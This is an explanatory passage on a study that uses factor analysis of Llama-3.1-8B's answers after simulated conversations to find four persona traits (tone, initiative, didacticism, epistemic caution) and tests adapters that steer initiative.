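The Big Five summarise how people differ, but models may differ in other ways, so *Persona Cartography* also looks for traits without assuming the Big Five. The researchers generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns each between Llama-3.1-8B and simulated users with varied characters and goals. After each conversation, the model answered 72 two-choice questions. Factor analysis, the method behind the Big Five, produced four factors from the answers: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about what it claims to know).

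The factors were fairly consistent within the model and partly reappeared in others. Initiative explained the most variation, and it resembles Yap's axis from deferring to acting. The two studies used different models and methods, so the resemblance is some evidence that readiness to act is a basic way assistants vary. For whole characters, *The Assistant Axis* found that the main dimension was instead closeness to the default Assistant.

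The four factors aren't a direct replacement for the Big Five, because they come from differences between conversations with one model rather than differences between people. They describe how Llama adapts to its users, and comparing different models could produce other factors. Factor analysis can also find only traits that the questions cover. Without questions about cruelty, for example, it couldn't produce a factor for evil.

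The first test gives little support to the idea that factors drawn from a model's own behaviour interfere with each other less than the Big Five do. The researchers trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it. The adapter for raising initiative worked as intended, but the one for lowering it was weaker and less specific. Both made the model less cautious about what it claimed to know.
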